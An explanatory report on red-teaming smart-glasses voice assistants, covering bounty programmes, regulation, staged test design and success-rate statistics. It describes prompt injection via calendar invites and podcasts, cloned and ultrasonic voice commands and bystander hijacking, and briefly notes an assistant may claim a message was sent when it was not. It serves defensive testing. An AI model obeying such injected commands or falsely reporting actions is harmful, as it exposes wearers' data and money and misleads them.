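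Meta's *Payout guidelines* offer up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", up to $20,000 for triggering privileged or dangerous actions, and up to $130,000 for reaching users' private content. A prompt injection that only makes the assistant say something odd therefore earns far less than one that emails the wearer's calendar to a stranger.

The terms also require researchers to use test accounts where possible and to get written consent before interacting with anyone else's real account. Playing "Hey Meta" in a train carriage to see whose glasses respond would break the consent rule.

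Google started a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000 according to NoypiGeeks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope, while NoypiGeeks gave an injection that makes a Google Home device unlock a front door as an example of a bug Google wanted reported. The two reports are compatible if Google pays for the unauthorised action, which it calls a "rogue action", and not for the injection alone. A researcher who used a calendar invitation to make Gemini send a message from Google and Samsung's glasses could plausibly claim a reward, but neither report mentions glasses.

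Amazon, which has sold Alexa glasses called Echo Frames, opened an invitation-only programme for its Nova AI models in November 2025. It offers rewards of $200 to $25,000 for finding flaws such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Because the programme is for models, it doesn't appear to cover flaws in how a pair of glasses wakes up.

In October 2025, Apple raised its rewards for reporting security flaws to as much as $2 million for the most serious attacks on its devices and $1 million for radio attacks from nearby. It has also fixed flaws that let someone holding a locked iPhone get private data from Siri, and credited the researchers who found them. Apple treats these as security flaws because the lock should have prevented that access. An attack using a voice that resembles the owner's is harder to classify, because no company claims its voice check rejects every imitation.

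### What developers disclose about testing speech

AI companies also attack their own models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o is one of the most detailed on speech. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI also converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech and compared the model's answers to the written and spoken versions.

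Those tests mainly checked whether a user could get harmful output from the model by speaking to it. They included checks on whether the model would imitate someone's voice or identify a speaker. They did not focus on whether a second person in the room could take over the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic test speech leaves out background noise and people talking over one another. It also reported anecdotal signs that poor sound, noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Smart glasses are exposed to such conditions when worn on a street.

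In 2025 Google DeepMind described how it attacks Gemini with instructions hidden in content the model retrieves. In the main scenario, an attacker's email tries to make an assistant send the user's private information to the attacker. Automated attackers rewrite the email repeatedly until a version works, which is much closer to the threat a wearer faces. But the hidden instructions are text, so the results don't show how Gemini handles a sentence spoken by a passer-by.

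Neither document reports a test on glasses or earbuds. Even a thorough test of the model would miss weaknesses in the parts that come before it, such as the wake-word detector, the microphones and the Bluetooth link. The glasses maker may also have bought the model from another company. Somebody has to test the assembled product, and the company that sells it is the obvious candidate.

### What the law requires

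The table lists the main product-security rules that apply to smart glasses as of December 2026. None specifically requires makers to test their products with spoofed speech.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity requirements | 1 August 2025 | Protect networks, personal data and, for products that transfer money, users against fraud |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
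| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Assess risks, prevent unauthorised access, test regularly and fix flaws |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a stated period of security updates |
| California's law on connected devices | 1 January 2020 | "Reasonable" security features suited to the device |

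The EU's radio rules cover glasses even if they reach the internet only through a phone. Their data-protection requirement explicitly includes equipment worn on the body. Glasses that let the wearer pay for things may also have to meet the fraud requirement, depending on how the payment works.

Makers can show that they comply by following a European standard, EN 18031, which has three parts, one for each requirement. A maker that follows it fully can usually assess its own product, but one that departs from it needs an independent body to do the assessment. The European Commission accepted the standard in January 2025 with restrictions. For example, following it isn't enough to show compliance if the product lets the user go without a password.

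EN 18031 requires suitable access control and authentication, and an assessor examines both the maker's documents and the working product. These requirements could cover a microphone that accepts commands, but the standard leaves the method of authentication largely to the maker. It also makes exceptions where a product's intended function depends on open access, and a maker could argue that answering anyone who says the wake word is the intended function. The standard does not specify a test with a recorded, cloned or inaudible voice, so glasses could pass without anyone trying one on them.

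The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products with software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties also apply to products already on sale. When a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

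Under these duties, a maker would have to report that criminals were stealing Bluetooth link keys from one of its models of glasses. It is less clear how the duties apply to voice attacks. The mass activation at Meta's Connect event would not have counted as an exploited flaw, because nobody there meant any harm. If a thief used someone else's glasses to send messages by voice, the maker would first have to decide whether obeying a stranger is a flaw or just how the product works. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which favours reporting, but a court might have to settle the question.

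From December 2027 the Act will come closer to requiring voice tests. Makers will have to assess their product's risks, protect it against unauthorised access and carry out "effective and regular tests". A maker whose risk assessment lists bystanders' commands will need to show what it did about them. The Act imposes stricter assessment on some products, including smart-home assistants and wearables for children or health monitoring. It doesn't name ordinary smart glasses among them, so most makers will probably still be able to assess their own products.

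The EU's **AI Act** explicitly requires adversarial testing, but of models rather than devices. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them for risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A stranger's message to Ana isn't that large a risk, and the duty falls on the model's developer even when another company sells the glasses.

Britain's three requirements do not address any of the voice attacks, so a maker could meet all of them with glasses that obey everyone within earshot. Makers must at least publish a contact for reporting flaws, which gives researchers somewhere to send their findings. They must also state an update period, so buyers know how long the maker will keep fixing such problems.

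The United States has no general federal security law for consumer devices. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. California law requires reasonable security, which could in principle cover voice commands, but its only detailed example concerns passwords. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, so a maker takes a legal risk if it advertises that its glasses respond only to their owner when a recording can fool them. Companies have a reason to say little about who can give commands, because a maker that promises nothing avoids that particular risk.

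## How should an adversarial testing programme be organised?

Neither the law nor the hacking contests give makers a test for whether a stranger can message Ana through a pair of glasses, so a maker that wants to know has to design one. A programme for smart glasses can follow the order of work in OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. Testers define the scope, study the system, identify the threats, write attack scenarios, run them, rate the results, fix the problems and test again. A programme for smart glasses would add stages for sound that travels through a room.

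### Recording the product and its attackers

Testers should first write down exactly what they are testing: the model and generation of the glasses, the firmware, the phone and its operating system, the companion app, and the AI model if the maker reveals it. They should also note the settings, such as whether the glasses accept follow-up questions without the wake word. They should record the date too, because a maker can change the AI model on its servers without updating the glasses.

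Reporting the firmware version lets other people check a result. IPVM, which tests security products, found that Ray-Ban Meta glasses could still record after someone drilled out the recording light, according to Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal*. IPVM named the firmware, v25.0, so a tester with a later version can repeat the test and see whether Meta has fixed the problem.

The team then lists everything the glasses do by voice, including changes to their own settings, and everyone who might attack them. Xu and colleagues list four threats to smart glasses: commands in background sound, speech from someone other than the wearer, replayed or synthetic speech, and a thief who imitates the owner. Their list suits a study of voice checks, but a maker that used it alone would miss attacks that use a stolen Bluetooth key or an instruction planted in a calendar entry.

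The test plan should also include the maker's public promises, because testers can turn them into pass criteria. Meta tells buyers that its glasses are "active on your command only", so they should not respond when anyone but the wearer speaks. The glasses that woke up at the Connect keynote would have failed this test.

Before attacking a protection, testers should confirm that it works in normal use. OWASP points out that otherwise they can't tell whether the attack defeated the protection or the protection never worked. For a voice check, this means recording how often the glasses obey the wearer and how often they activate when nobody has spoken to them.

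### The attack table

The team then combines its lists of attack routes and actions into one table, where each cell is a possible test. The example below is for imaginary glasses that activate for any voice, read a message back and send it after a spoken "yes", and compare the speaker with a stored voiceprint before making a payment.

The first number in each cell is likelihood. It is 3 if an ordinary voice is enough, 2 if the attacker needs a loudspeaker or prepared audio, and 1 if they need specialist equipment or have to beat a check that should stop them. The second number is harm, which is 1 if the wearer can undo most of the damage, 2 if they can't, and 3 if they could lose money. The scores are judgements made for this example, not measurements.

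| Attack route | Take a photo | Message a contact | Pay by scanning a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander speaks aloud | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Loudspeaker plays a clone of the wearer's voice | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Speaker or podcaster plants an instruction | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Attacker plays an ultrasonic command | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
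| Laptop poses as the wearer's headset | Not possible | 1 × 2 = 2 | Not possible |

The laptop in the last row reaches the assistant on the phone, which can send a message but doesn't control the glasses' camera or their payment service.

Testing should start with the two cells that score 6, a bystander who sends a message and a cloned voice that makes a payment. Multiplying the scores can give very different harms the same result, though. A bystander who takes a photo and a podcaster who triggers a payment both score 3, although the first is usually a nuisance and the second is theft. OWASP warns against dismissing a rare, high-impact outcome merely because testers seldom see it, so the team should run at least one round of tests on every possible cell in the payment column.

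The table has 13 possible cells. If the team has time to test only eight, it should report the other five as untested, because readers might otherwise assume they passed. OWASP treats such gaps as findings.

Scoring likelihood by what the attacker needs is quick, but the score doesn't reflect whether anyone has carried out the attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American research nonprofit, labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It rates prompt injection in general as realized, but indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside content, only as demonstrated. A team could add similar labels to its own table and raise a score when someone demonstrates the attack on a comparable device.

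### What general guidance leaves out

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can only use it, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST recommends testing defences against attackers who know about them, because stronger attacks have often broken published defences. This applies directly to a liveness detector on glasses. But NIST's examples of physical attacks are all visual, such as printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make software misread road signs. Its main audio example is Carlini and Wagner's altered waveform, and it doesn't discuss whether the recording would still work when played in a room.

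MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks by a bystander in principle. Its *Physical Environment Access* entry describes an attacker who influences a model by changing what it collects from its surroundings, but doesn't mention microphones. The examples in *Physical Countermeasures* are stickers, T-shirts, laser pointers and light bulbs. Cloned voices appear in an entry about phone scams, where the attacker is trying to fool a person. In May, MITRE (2026) announced playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, with prompt injection among the first scenarios.

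OWASP comes closest to covering sound. In its procedure for altered inputs, it mentions decibel limits for audio and tells testers to consider noise, interference and timing. It also recommends a separate test of whether an attacker could produce the input in the real world. However, its worked example of a physical limit is a low-resolution camera, and it doesn't specify the loudspeaker's distance or angle, or whether anyone should be wearing the device.

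OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of the system's behaviour in use. The microphones and wake-word detector could fall under implementation testing, but a team working from these four headings could easily overlook them.

### Five stages, from a file to a street

Testing every attack on people in a street would be slow and risky, so the team starts with quick, low-risk tests and then tries the promising attacks in more realistic conditions. ATLAS describes attackers working in a similar order, checking an attack digitally before using it in the physical world.

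| Stage | When a case moves on | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital test | The attack works at least once | Anything that happens to the sound before it reaches the software |
| Simulated rooms | The attack works in at least one realistic room | Quirks of the real microphones and frame |
| Over-the-air test on a dummy head | The attack works repeatedly, and more often than accidental activations would explain | Movement, vibration of the skull, and whether a wearer would notice |
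| Test on consenting wearers | The attack still works when the wearer can hear it and respond | The distractions of ordinary life |
| Supervised field trial | The team has enough evidence to rate the problem | Any place or situation that the trial left out |

Some attacks can skip stages. Ultrasonic and laser attacks depend on the microphone hardware, so they should start on the dummy head. Bluetooth and calendar attacks don't use sound in the room, so they can go straight from a digital test to the real device. The team should send a random sample of the attacks that fail at each stage on to the next, because some of them may still work later. If a digital test exposes an obvious fault, the maker can fix it without waiting for a field trial.

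**Digital tests.** In the case of the bystander and Ana, the attacker has to get through five steps: the wake word, the request, the confirmation of the contact, the text of the message and the final "yes". If pₖ is the chance of passing step k after passing the earlier ones, the whole attack succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of an attack's five steps works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. By logging each step separately, the team can see where the attacker gets stuck and, later, which step a fix has changed.

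The team feeds the software recordings of many people saying the five lines. It also bypasses the AI model and sends tool calls straight to the software that checks permissions, as OWASP suggests. If that software sends an unconfirmed message, the read-back happens only if the model does it. Teams that want to test a liveness check can start with the sample data published by Xu and colleagues, who plan to release their full set of 16-channel recordings, including the replayed attacks.

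**Simulated rooms.** Software can add the echoes and noise of different rooms to the same recordings, using the room-sound model described for altered podcasts. This lets the team test many more conditions than it could set up by hand. Four distances, eight directions and three noise levels make 96 combinations. At 20 seconds per attempt, fifty attempts at each would take about 27 hours over the air, whereas a computer can run them overnight unattended.

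A realistic simulation must produce a separate signal for each microphone on the frame and account for how the wearer's head blocks sound. Without the differences between these signals, the software that favours sound from the wearer's mouth cannot work properly, and the test may overstate or understate how readily the assistant accepts a bystander's voice. This stage suits the maker better because outside researchers usually cannot feed these signals into a commercial product.

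The team puts the real glasses on a dummy head in a quiet, closed room. A loudspeaker in the head's mouth plays the wearer's speech, and another plays the bystander's from different positions. Testers should measure how loud the bystander's speech is at the glasses, not only at the loudspeaker, so that another laboratory can reproduce the test. They should then repeat the test in noise, and with both voices playing at once.

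Suppose an attack using a stranger's voice from one metre away completes all five steps in 12 of 40 attempts. The dummy can't show whether a wearer would have stopped the attack. It also can't fairly test a check that relies on vibration, because a loudspeaker in a plastic head doesn't shake the frame as a person's speech does. Such a check might reject the dummy's commands as well as the stranger's.

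**Consenting wearers.** Volunteers wear the glasses while they read, walk or hold a conversation, and a team member nearby tries to send the message. Testers record whether the volunteer hears the read-back, understands that something is wrong, and cancels in time. Volunteers who know exactly when an attack is coming will listen for it, so the team can tell them that false commands may occur without saying when, provided that an ethics review approves the plan and the team explains everything afterwards.

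If half the volunteers cancel the message, a 30% success rate falls to about 15%. A passenger who tried once on each of ten wearers would still send one or two messages on average.

The last stage is a field trial, in which testers use the glasses in realistic settings, such as a hired café or a private railway carriage, where everyone present has agreed to take part. They may find that an announcement drowns out the assistant's read-back, or that a bystander in the next seat is ideally placed to attack. A few hours of trials can't cover every street, accent or crowd, so a failed attack in the field is weak evidence that the glasses are secure unless the earlier stages support it.

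### The team

OWASP recommends that teams combine AI expertise with experience of attacking computer systems. Testing smart glasses also requires an acoustics specialist and a human-factors researcher. The acoustics specialist calibrates the loudspeakers and can tell whether an attack failed because it was too quiet or because the room echoed too much. The human-factors researcher designs the tests with wearers and checks that a fix doesn't make the glasses unusable for someone who is blind or can't tap the frame. For the AI and security work, the team needs one person who understands speech recognition and audio-language models and another who can test Bluetooth pairing. In a small company, one person may do two of these jobs.

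Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, notes that either the developer of a model or the company that deploys it can lead a red-team exercise. The company that sells the glasses is in the best position to lead, because the model's developer may never have heard what they pick up on a street.

The maker's own staff can read the logs, see the wake-word detector's score, test firmware before its release and act as white-box attackers. But they share the assumptions of the people who built the product, and may test only the protections they remember building. Outsiders test the glasses as sold and try things the designers didn't expect. Their main difficulty is that they often can't see why a command fails. An outside team working under contract can have both advantages if the maker gives it access to the logs. OWASP publishes criteria for assessing outside red-teaming companies and their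 tools, to which a maker could add a question about acoustic experience.

### What to automate

Software can already produce attacks faster than a team can play them. *Decoding Deception* (2025) reports generating subtly altered speech to attack open-source speech recognisers in under a minute. The alterations were 35 decibels quieter than the speech, so if a loudspeaker played the speech at 65 decibels, they would be at about 30 decibels, quieter than the background noise of a typical office. The result is a good reason to run automated digital tests on every new recogniser, but it doesn't show that the attack would work when played aloud in a room.

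Chen and colleagues have released the code for AudioHijack, their software for altering recordings. A maker could run it against each new version of its own model and keep the successful recordings for over-the-air tests.

Automation can also vary the conversation. *Aegis* (2026) is a red-teaming framework for voice agents in bank call centres, IT support and logistics dispatch. Its scenarios include bypassing authentication, gaining extra privileges and extracting private information. A similar tool for glasses could generate hundreds of ways to ask for a message to Ana, including requests that change the recipient halfway through. But *Aegis* covers services in which a caller talks to an agent, so a glasses maker would have to add scenarios in which a passer-by interrupts.

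The team should automate the scoring too. A script can play a command on the dummy head and then check whether the message arrived in Ana's test account. This is more reliable than judging the assistant's spoken reply, since the assistant may say it has sent a message when it hasn't. People still have to think of new attacks. OWASP notes that testing tools often rely on published attacks and won't necessarily protect against unknown ones.

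### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set out what testers may do, to whom, and when they must stop. The team should agree on them in writing before the first over-the-air test.

**Authorisation.** The owner of every device and account gives written permission, and so does any company whose servers the team intends to attack. The permission document lists the dates, places and attack routes, and identifies a person who can stop the test. Permission from a glasses maker doesn't cover the phone maker's assistant or a payment company.

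**Test accounts.** "Ana" is an account that the team controls, on a phone with no real contacts. Payments go to the team's own merchant account with a very low limit. No script should contain a real person's number or an emergency number, because speech recognisers make mistakes.

**Consent to recording.** Everyone within range of the microphones, including colleagues in the background, agrees to the recording. The consent form has to state that the maker may keep the audio on its servers and that contractors may hear it. The team also sets a date for deleting its own copies and those in the app.

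**Sound.** NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, recommends no more than eight hours a day at 85 decibels, and halves the time for each 3 decibels above that. At a level of L decibels, the daily limit in hours is

t = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3)

The loudest commands in the drone tests on smart speakers reached 95 decibels, and the exposure limit at that level is about 48 minutes. Ultrasound needs its own limits because people can't hear how loud it is. If an ultrasonic loudspeaker is as powerful as the one in the DolphinAttack tests, testers should aim it only at a dummy head and stay out of the beam.

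**Light and radio.** Laser tests also use a dummy head, in a room with no uncovered windows or reflective surfaces, and everyone wears eye protection rated for the laser. Strong radio signals can interfere with other equipment and may be illegal without a licence, so tests that use them belong in a shielded chamber. Bluetooth tests should target only the addresses of the team's own devices.

**Isolation.** A loudspeaker that plays "Hey Meta" in an open office may activate a colleague's glasses, just as the command at Connect activated the audience's. The team can put a spare pair of the same model outside the test room. If the spare pair responds, the room isn't isolated and the test stops. For a field trial in a hired carriage, the team can ask everyone on board to switch off their own assistants. Because the carriage has thin walls, the team can also keep the command no louder than a normal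 voice.

### Testing after the session starts

A test that checks a protection only once, at the start of a session, can miss a serious flaw. The recording light on Meta's glasses is an example. The glasses already refused to start recording if something covered the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that would also disable the camera if the glasses detected that someone had damaged the light, according to Fortune (2026).

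Wearers found an easier way round the recording-light check. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explains that the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so wearers started recording and then covered it. Engadget's *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* reports that online tutorials had repeatedly shown how. In late August Meta began releasing an update that stops the camera if someone covers the light during a recording.

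The fix leaves some questions for testers. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, notes that Meta hasn't published how often the glasses check the light, how they detect a cover, which firmware version contains the change, or whether all models behave the same way. A wearer could still capture some video before the next check. Kuo adds that a two-dollar sticker reportedly defeats the light without the glasses detecting it, so the new check may be testing for the wrong thing, however often it runs.

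The wearer is the attacker in this case, and no voice is involved. But a voice check can fail in the same way, and Siri's did in 2017, when it checked the voice only on the wake word. Suppose a maker improves on this by checking who is speaking for an instant every T seconds. A bystander's command that lasts d seconds, and is shorter than T, falls entirely between two checks with probability

1 − d/T

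if it starts at a random moment. With a check every four seconds, a one-second command would escape 75% of the time. A check on the whole of each command would close this gap.

The team should therefore repeat the bystander's message at several points in a session:

- just after the wearer has finished a request, while the microphone is still open for a follow-up
- in the middle of a Live AI session or a video call
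- while a message from the wearer is waiting for its "yes"
- after the wearer has put the glasses down without locking them
- when the phone reconnects after losing the Bluetooth link

The third may be the most dangerous for a product that checks only the opening command, because the wearer starts the message to Ana and the bystander just has to add a sentence to the dictation.

### Severity and fixes

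OWASP recommends rating a finding by how much the assistant can do without a person, whether the effect persists into later sessions, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. For glasses, it also matters how many people a single attack can reach and whether the wearer is likely to notice in time.

In the example, the bystander needs no equipment and Ana can't unread the message, but the attacker has to be present, reaches one wearer at a time and risks a confrontation, so "high" is a reasonable rating. The attack that uses a cloned voice to make a payment might rate as "critical" even with a lower success rate, particularly if the thief can try again, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A report should therefore give the success rate and the conditions, not only a pass or a fail.

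The rating should determine what the maker does next. If a problem is critical, the maker can disable the action on its servers the same day, or require confirmation on the phone, while engineers work on a permanent fix. This is faster than a firmware update, which protects only the wearers who install it. A low-rated problem can wait for the next regular update. Someone with the authority to delay a release should sign any decision to leave a problem unfixed.

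For the message to Ana, the maker might replace the spoken "yes" with a tap on the frame. Improving the voice check as well would protect actions that need no confirmation, such as taking photographs.

### Retesting

The team first repeats the 40 dummy-head attempts with the same recordings, positions and noise, so that the fix is the only difference. Then it looks for ways around the tap requirement. A bystander could say "yes" anyway, in case spoken approval still works on an earlier version of the phone app. They could also ask the glasses to turn the requirement off. If a single tap also pauses music, they could start a message while a song is playing, and the wearer might approve it while trying to pause the song. OWASP also suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or tiredness from repeated approvals leads a person to approve something they shouldn't, which requires tests with people.

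Next, the team checks that wearers, including those with limited use of their hands, can still send messages. It also repeats the tests in neighbouring cells of the table, because if messages need a tap but calls don't, the bystander may call someone instead.

The maker then keeps the successful attacks as a permanent test set and runs it after every change to the firmware, the phone app or the AI model. A model change can undo a fix even when the firmware stays the same, for instance if the new version stops reading messages back. Owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses reported recordings without the wake word after a software update in 2026, a fault these tests might have caught. Because engineers may tune the product to pass a fixed set, the team should add new voices, rooms and attacks each time. It should also revisit the likelihood scores in the table whenever researchers publish a new method.

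### Disclosure

An outside researcher should report a flaw privately to the maker, with the versions tested, the conditions and the success rate, and agree on a publication date. The KU Leuven researchers, for example, gave Google a 150-day disclosure window for the Fast Pair flaws. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Mistral and Microsoft, along with proof-of-concept attacks. If the weakness lies in a component, the researcher also has to tell the supplier, who may be the only one able to identify the other products that contain that component.

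A maker that finds a flaw itself should tell wearers which models and versions it affects, what an attacker could do, and what to change until the update arrives. In the EU it will also have to notify the authorities if someone is already exploiting the flaw. It can explain the principle of the attack and publish the measurements without releasing working attack recordings, which anyone could play to glasses that haven't been updated.

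## How should the tests be measured?

In the dummy-head example, a stranger's voice sent the message to Ana in 12 of 40 attempts. The 30% success rate doesn't show what stopped the other 28, and another 40 attempts could easily give 20% or 40%. Testers therefore need to score each stage of an attack separately and decide before they start how many trials they need.

### Success in stages

On glasses that check who is speaking, a stranger's command has to get through four stages. The glasses have to accept the wake word, the software has to get the words right, the wearer check has to accept the voice, and the assistant has to carry out the action. If commands pass these stages 80%, 90%, 4% and 90% of the time, the success rate per attempt, calculated as for the five steps of the message to Ana, is

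0.8 × 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6%. Without the wearer check it would be 65%, so nearly all the protection in this invented example comes from one component. If a software update broke that component, the attack would work 25 times as often.

Results can differ widely depending on which stage testers count. When Walker and colleagues played volunteers' recorded voices at 75 decibels through an uninsulated wall, the Google Home mini woke up in 95% of attempts on average but never accepted the command that followed.

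Chen and colleagues reported results for each stage of an attack in which an altered recording made Voxtral Mini look up a user's calendar and email the entries. The model gave the response the attacker wanted in 89% of trials but completed the whole action in only 59%. It called the tools in 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had correct syntax, and 96% of the correct ones ran properly. Most of the failures therefore happened because the model didn't make both calls.

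### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2.6% per attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 41% chance of getting through.

Real attempts are often not independent. The 4% pass rate at the wearer check could mean that the check accepts any voice one time in 25, or that it always accepts one voice in 25 and always rejects the rest. In the second case, a stranger using their own voice has only about a 4% chance, however many times they try. But an attacker who tries 20 synthetic voices five times each has about a 56% chance. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating the attack with each voice and listing the results for each one.

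Attempts also affect one another if the wearer notices the first one, or if the same background noise lasts through all of them. The maker can limit failed attempts. In Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, Google requires phones with weaker fingerprint or face checks to ask for a PIN, pattern or password after three wrong attempts, or after four hours without use. A three-attempt limit on the glasses would cut the attacker's chance in the example from 41% to about 8%. But a bystander could then fail three times on purpose to make the wearer take out their phone, so testers should try that too.

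### What a clean result proves

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this is an upper 95% bound, the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an attack's true success rate were higher than the bound, all n trials would fail less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 5% with 59 trials and about 1% with 300. Testers can estimate it quickly by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

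Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The original 12 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 45%. If all 40 attacks failed in the retest after the tap requirement was added, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is too high for a payment.

These bounds assume independent trials, but many recordings of a few people don't meet that condition. In Walker and colleagues' test at 85 decibels through a door, with an Echo Dot one metre behind it, ten attempts with each of twelve voices succeeded 49% of the time on average. Three voices worked every time and four never did. Based on the results for each voice, the 120 trials carry about as much information as 15 or 16 independent ones. The margin of error is therefore about 28 percentage points either way, rather than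 the 9 that 120 independent trials would give.

Testers can estimate this effect with the formula

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per speaker and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same speaker. It is 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if the speaker decides the result. Suppose ten speakers record 30 commands each and none of the 300 attacks succeeds. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 44, and the upper bound is nearly 7%. If ρ is 1, they count as ten, and the bound is 26%. It is therefore better to record 100 people three times each than ten people 30 times each.

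### Which conditions to vary

Distance and angle change how loud the attacker's voice is at each microphone. Room noise and echoes can hide the command, but they can also stop the wearer from hearing the reply. If the glasses check vibration or the position of the wearer's mouth, testers also need to vary movement and fit, because a loose frame or a turning head changes both signals. Both the wearers and the attackers should include people with different accents and languages.

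Published experiments leave out many of these conditions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, participants sat still in a quiet room, and the loudspeaker was level with the dummy's head and as loud as the genuine speech. The tests don't cover a standing passenger, who speaks from above a seated wearer and can be louder.

Microphone layout also matters, because a check that works on one model may fail on another, as Xu and colleagues showed by imitating the Ray-Ban Meta and Rokid layouts. Recording quality can matter too. When the researchers used all 14 ordinary microphones but cut the audio from 96,000 to 16,000 samples a second, a rate typical of commercial glasses, accuracy against the dummy wearer fell from 76% to 66%. Android also warns testers that a voice check calibrated with several microphones in an echo-free room behaves very differently on a single-microphone device in a noisy place.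 The tests should therefore use the actual product.

Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six attack routes, four distances, three noise levels, ten wearers and 20 repeats make

6 × 4 × 3 × 10 × 20 = 14,400 trials

At 20 seconds each, they would take 80 hours. Adding four angles would raise that to 320.

A screening round makes the work manageable. The team could first test all 72 combinations of route, distance and noise with two wearers and five repeats, which takes 720 trials. It would then pick the distance and noise level at which each route worked best and test those six combinations with ten wearers and 20 repeats, which takes another 1,200 trials. The total is 1,920 trials, or less than 11 hours.

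Android's method for testing face recognition is similar. Testers move a photo or mask through a range of angles in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, and then measure the success rate there. If no position stands out, they use a standard one.

The screening round has only ten trials per combination, so an attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. The team should therefore keep every route in the main test, even one that never succeeded in screening. It should also leave the screening trials out of the final success rate, because the combination that did best in screening may have done so partly by luck.

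### What the biometric standards measure

Makers of fingerprint and face scanners already have standard ways to measure spoofing. The international standard *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines several error rates. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool the sensor, for example with a fake fingerprint. The table shows what the main rates in that standard and in Android's tests would mean for glasses.

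| Measure | Definition | On smart glasses |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, Android | Share of random wrong inputs that the device accepts | Bystanders speaking in their own voices |
| Impostor acceptance rate, Android | Share of attempts to mimic the owner that succeed | A person imitating the owner's accent and tone |
| Spoof acceptance rate, Android | Share of recordings or copies of the owner that the device accepts | A recording of the owner played from a loudspeaker |
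| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), ISO/IEC | Share of attacks of one type that the spoof detector takes for genuine | Loudspeaker commands that pass the liveness check |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), ISO/IEC | Share of genuine inputs that the spoof detector takes for attacks | Wearer's commands that fail the liveness check |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), ISO/IEC | Share of attacks of one type that the whole system accepts | Recorded or cloned commands that pass both the liveness check and speaker verification |
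| Attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR), ISO/IEC | Share of attacks of one type that get no response | Commands too quiet to wake the glasses |

The non-response rate matters because Android leaves out attempts that don't give the phone enough data to compare. Suppose testers play 100 recordings, 60 don't wake the glasses, and 4 get a command through. The success rate is 4% of all attempts, but 10% of the attempts that got a response. The 10% is a better guide to what an attacker could do with a louder speaker, so a report should include both figures.

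Android also requires testers to show that a fake would pass if the spoof detection were off. For glasses, this means checking that a cloned voice matches the owner's voiceprint. If it doesn't, testers can't learn anything about the liveness check from its rejection.

ISO/IEC requires a separate result for each attack type and gives an example of why. Testers try ten types of fake on two systems, 100 times each. One system detects 90% of the attacks overall but misses every attack of one type, while the other detects 85% of each type. The system with the better average is less secure, because an attacker who finds its weakness will always get in. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' imitation of the Ray-Ban Meta layout would average nearly 90% accuracy across the seven attack settings, although it could not tell a dummy wearer from a real one.

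These standards only partly cover voice attacks on glasses. ISO/IEC covers only attacks at the sensor, so it excludes attacks that use a stolen Bluetooth key. It also excludes tests of overall system security, so it doesn't cover an attack that plants a sentence in a talk the wearer asks the assistant to summarise. Android's detailed instructions are for faces and fingerprints. For voices, Android mainly tells testers to use high-quality recordings of the owner and to have people of different genders and accents listen to the owner and mimic them.

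ISO/IEC also warns that different laboratories may get different error rates, because a more skilled tester can make the same type of attack work more often. Results for one set of fakes don't carry over to new ones. Even slight changes to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so a maker of glasses can't rely on a test of last year's model.

### False rejections beside every attack result

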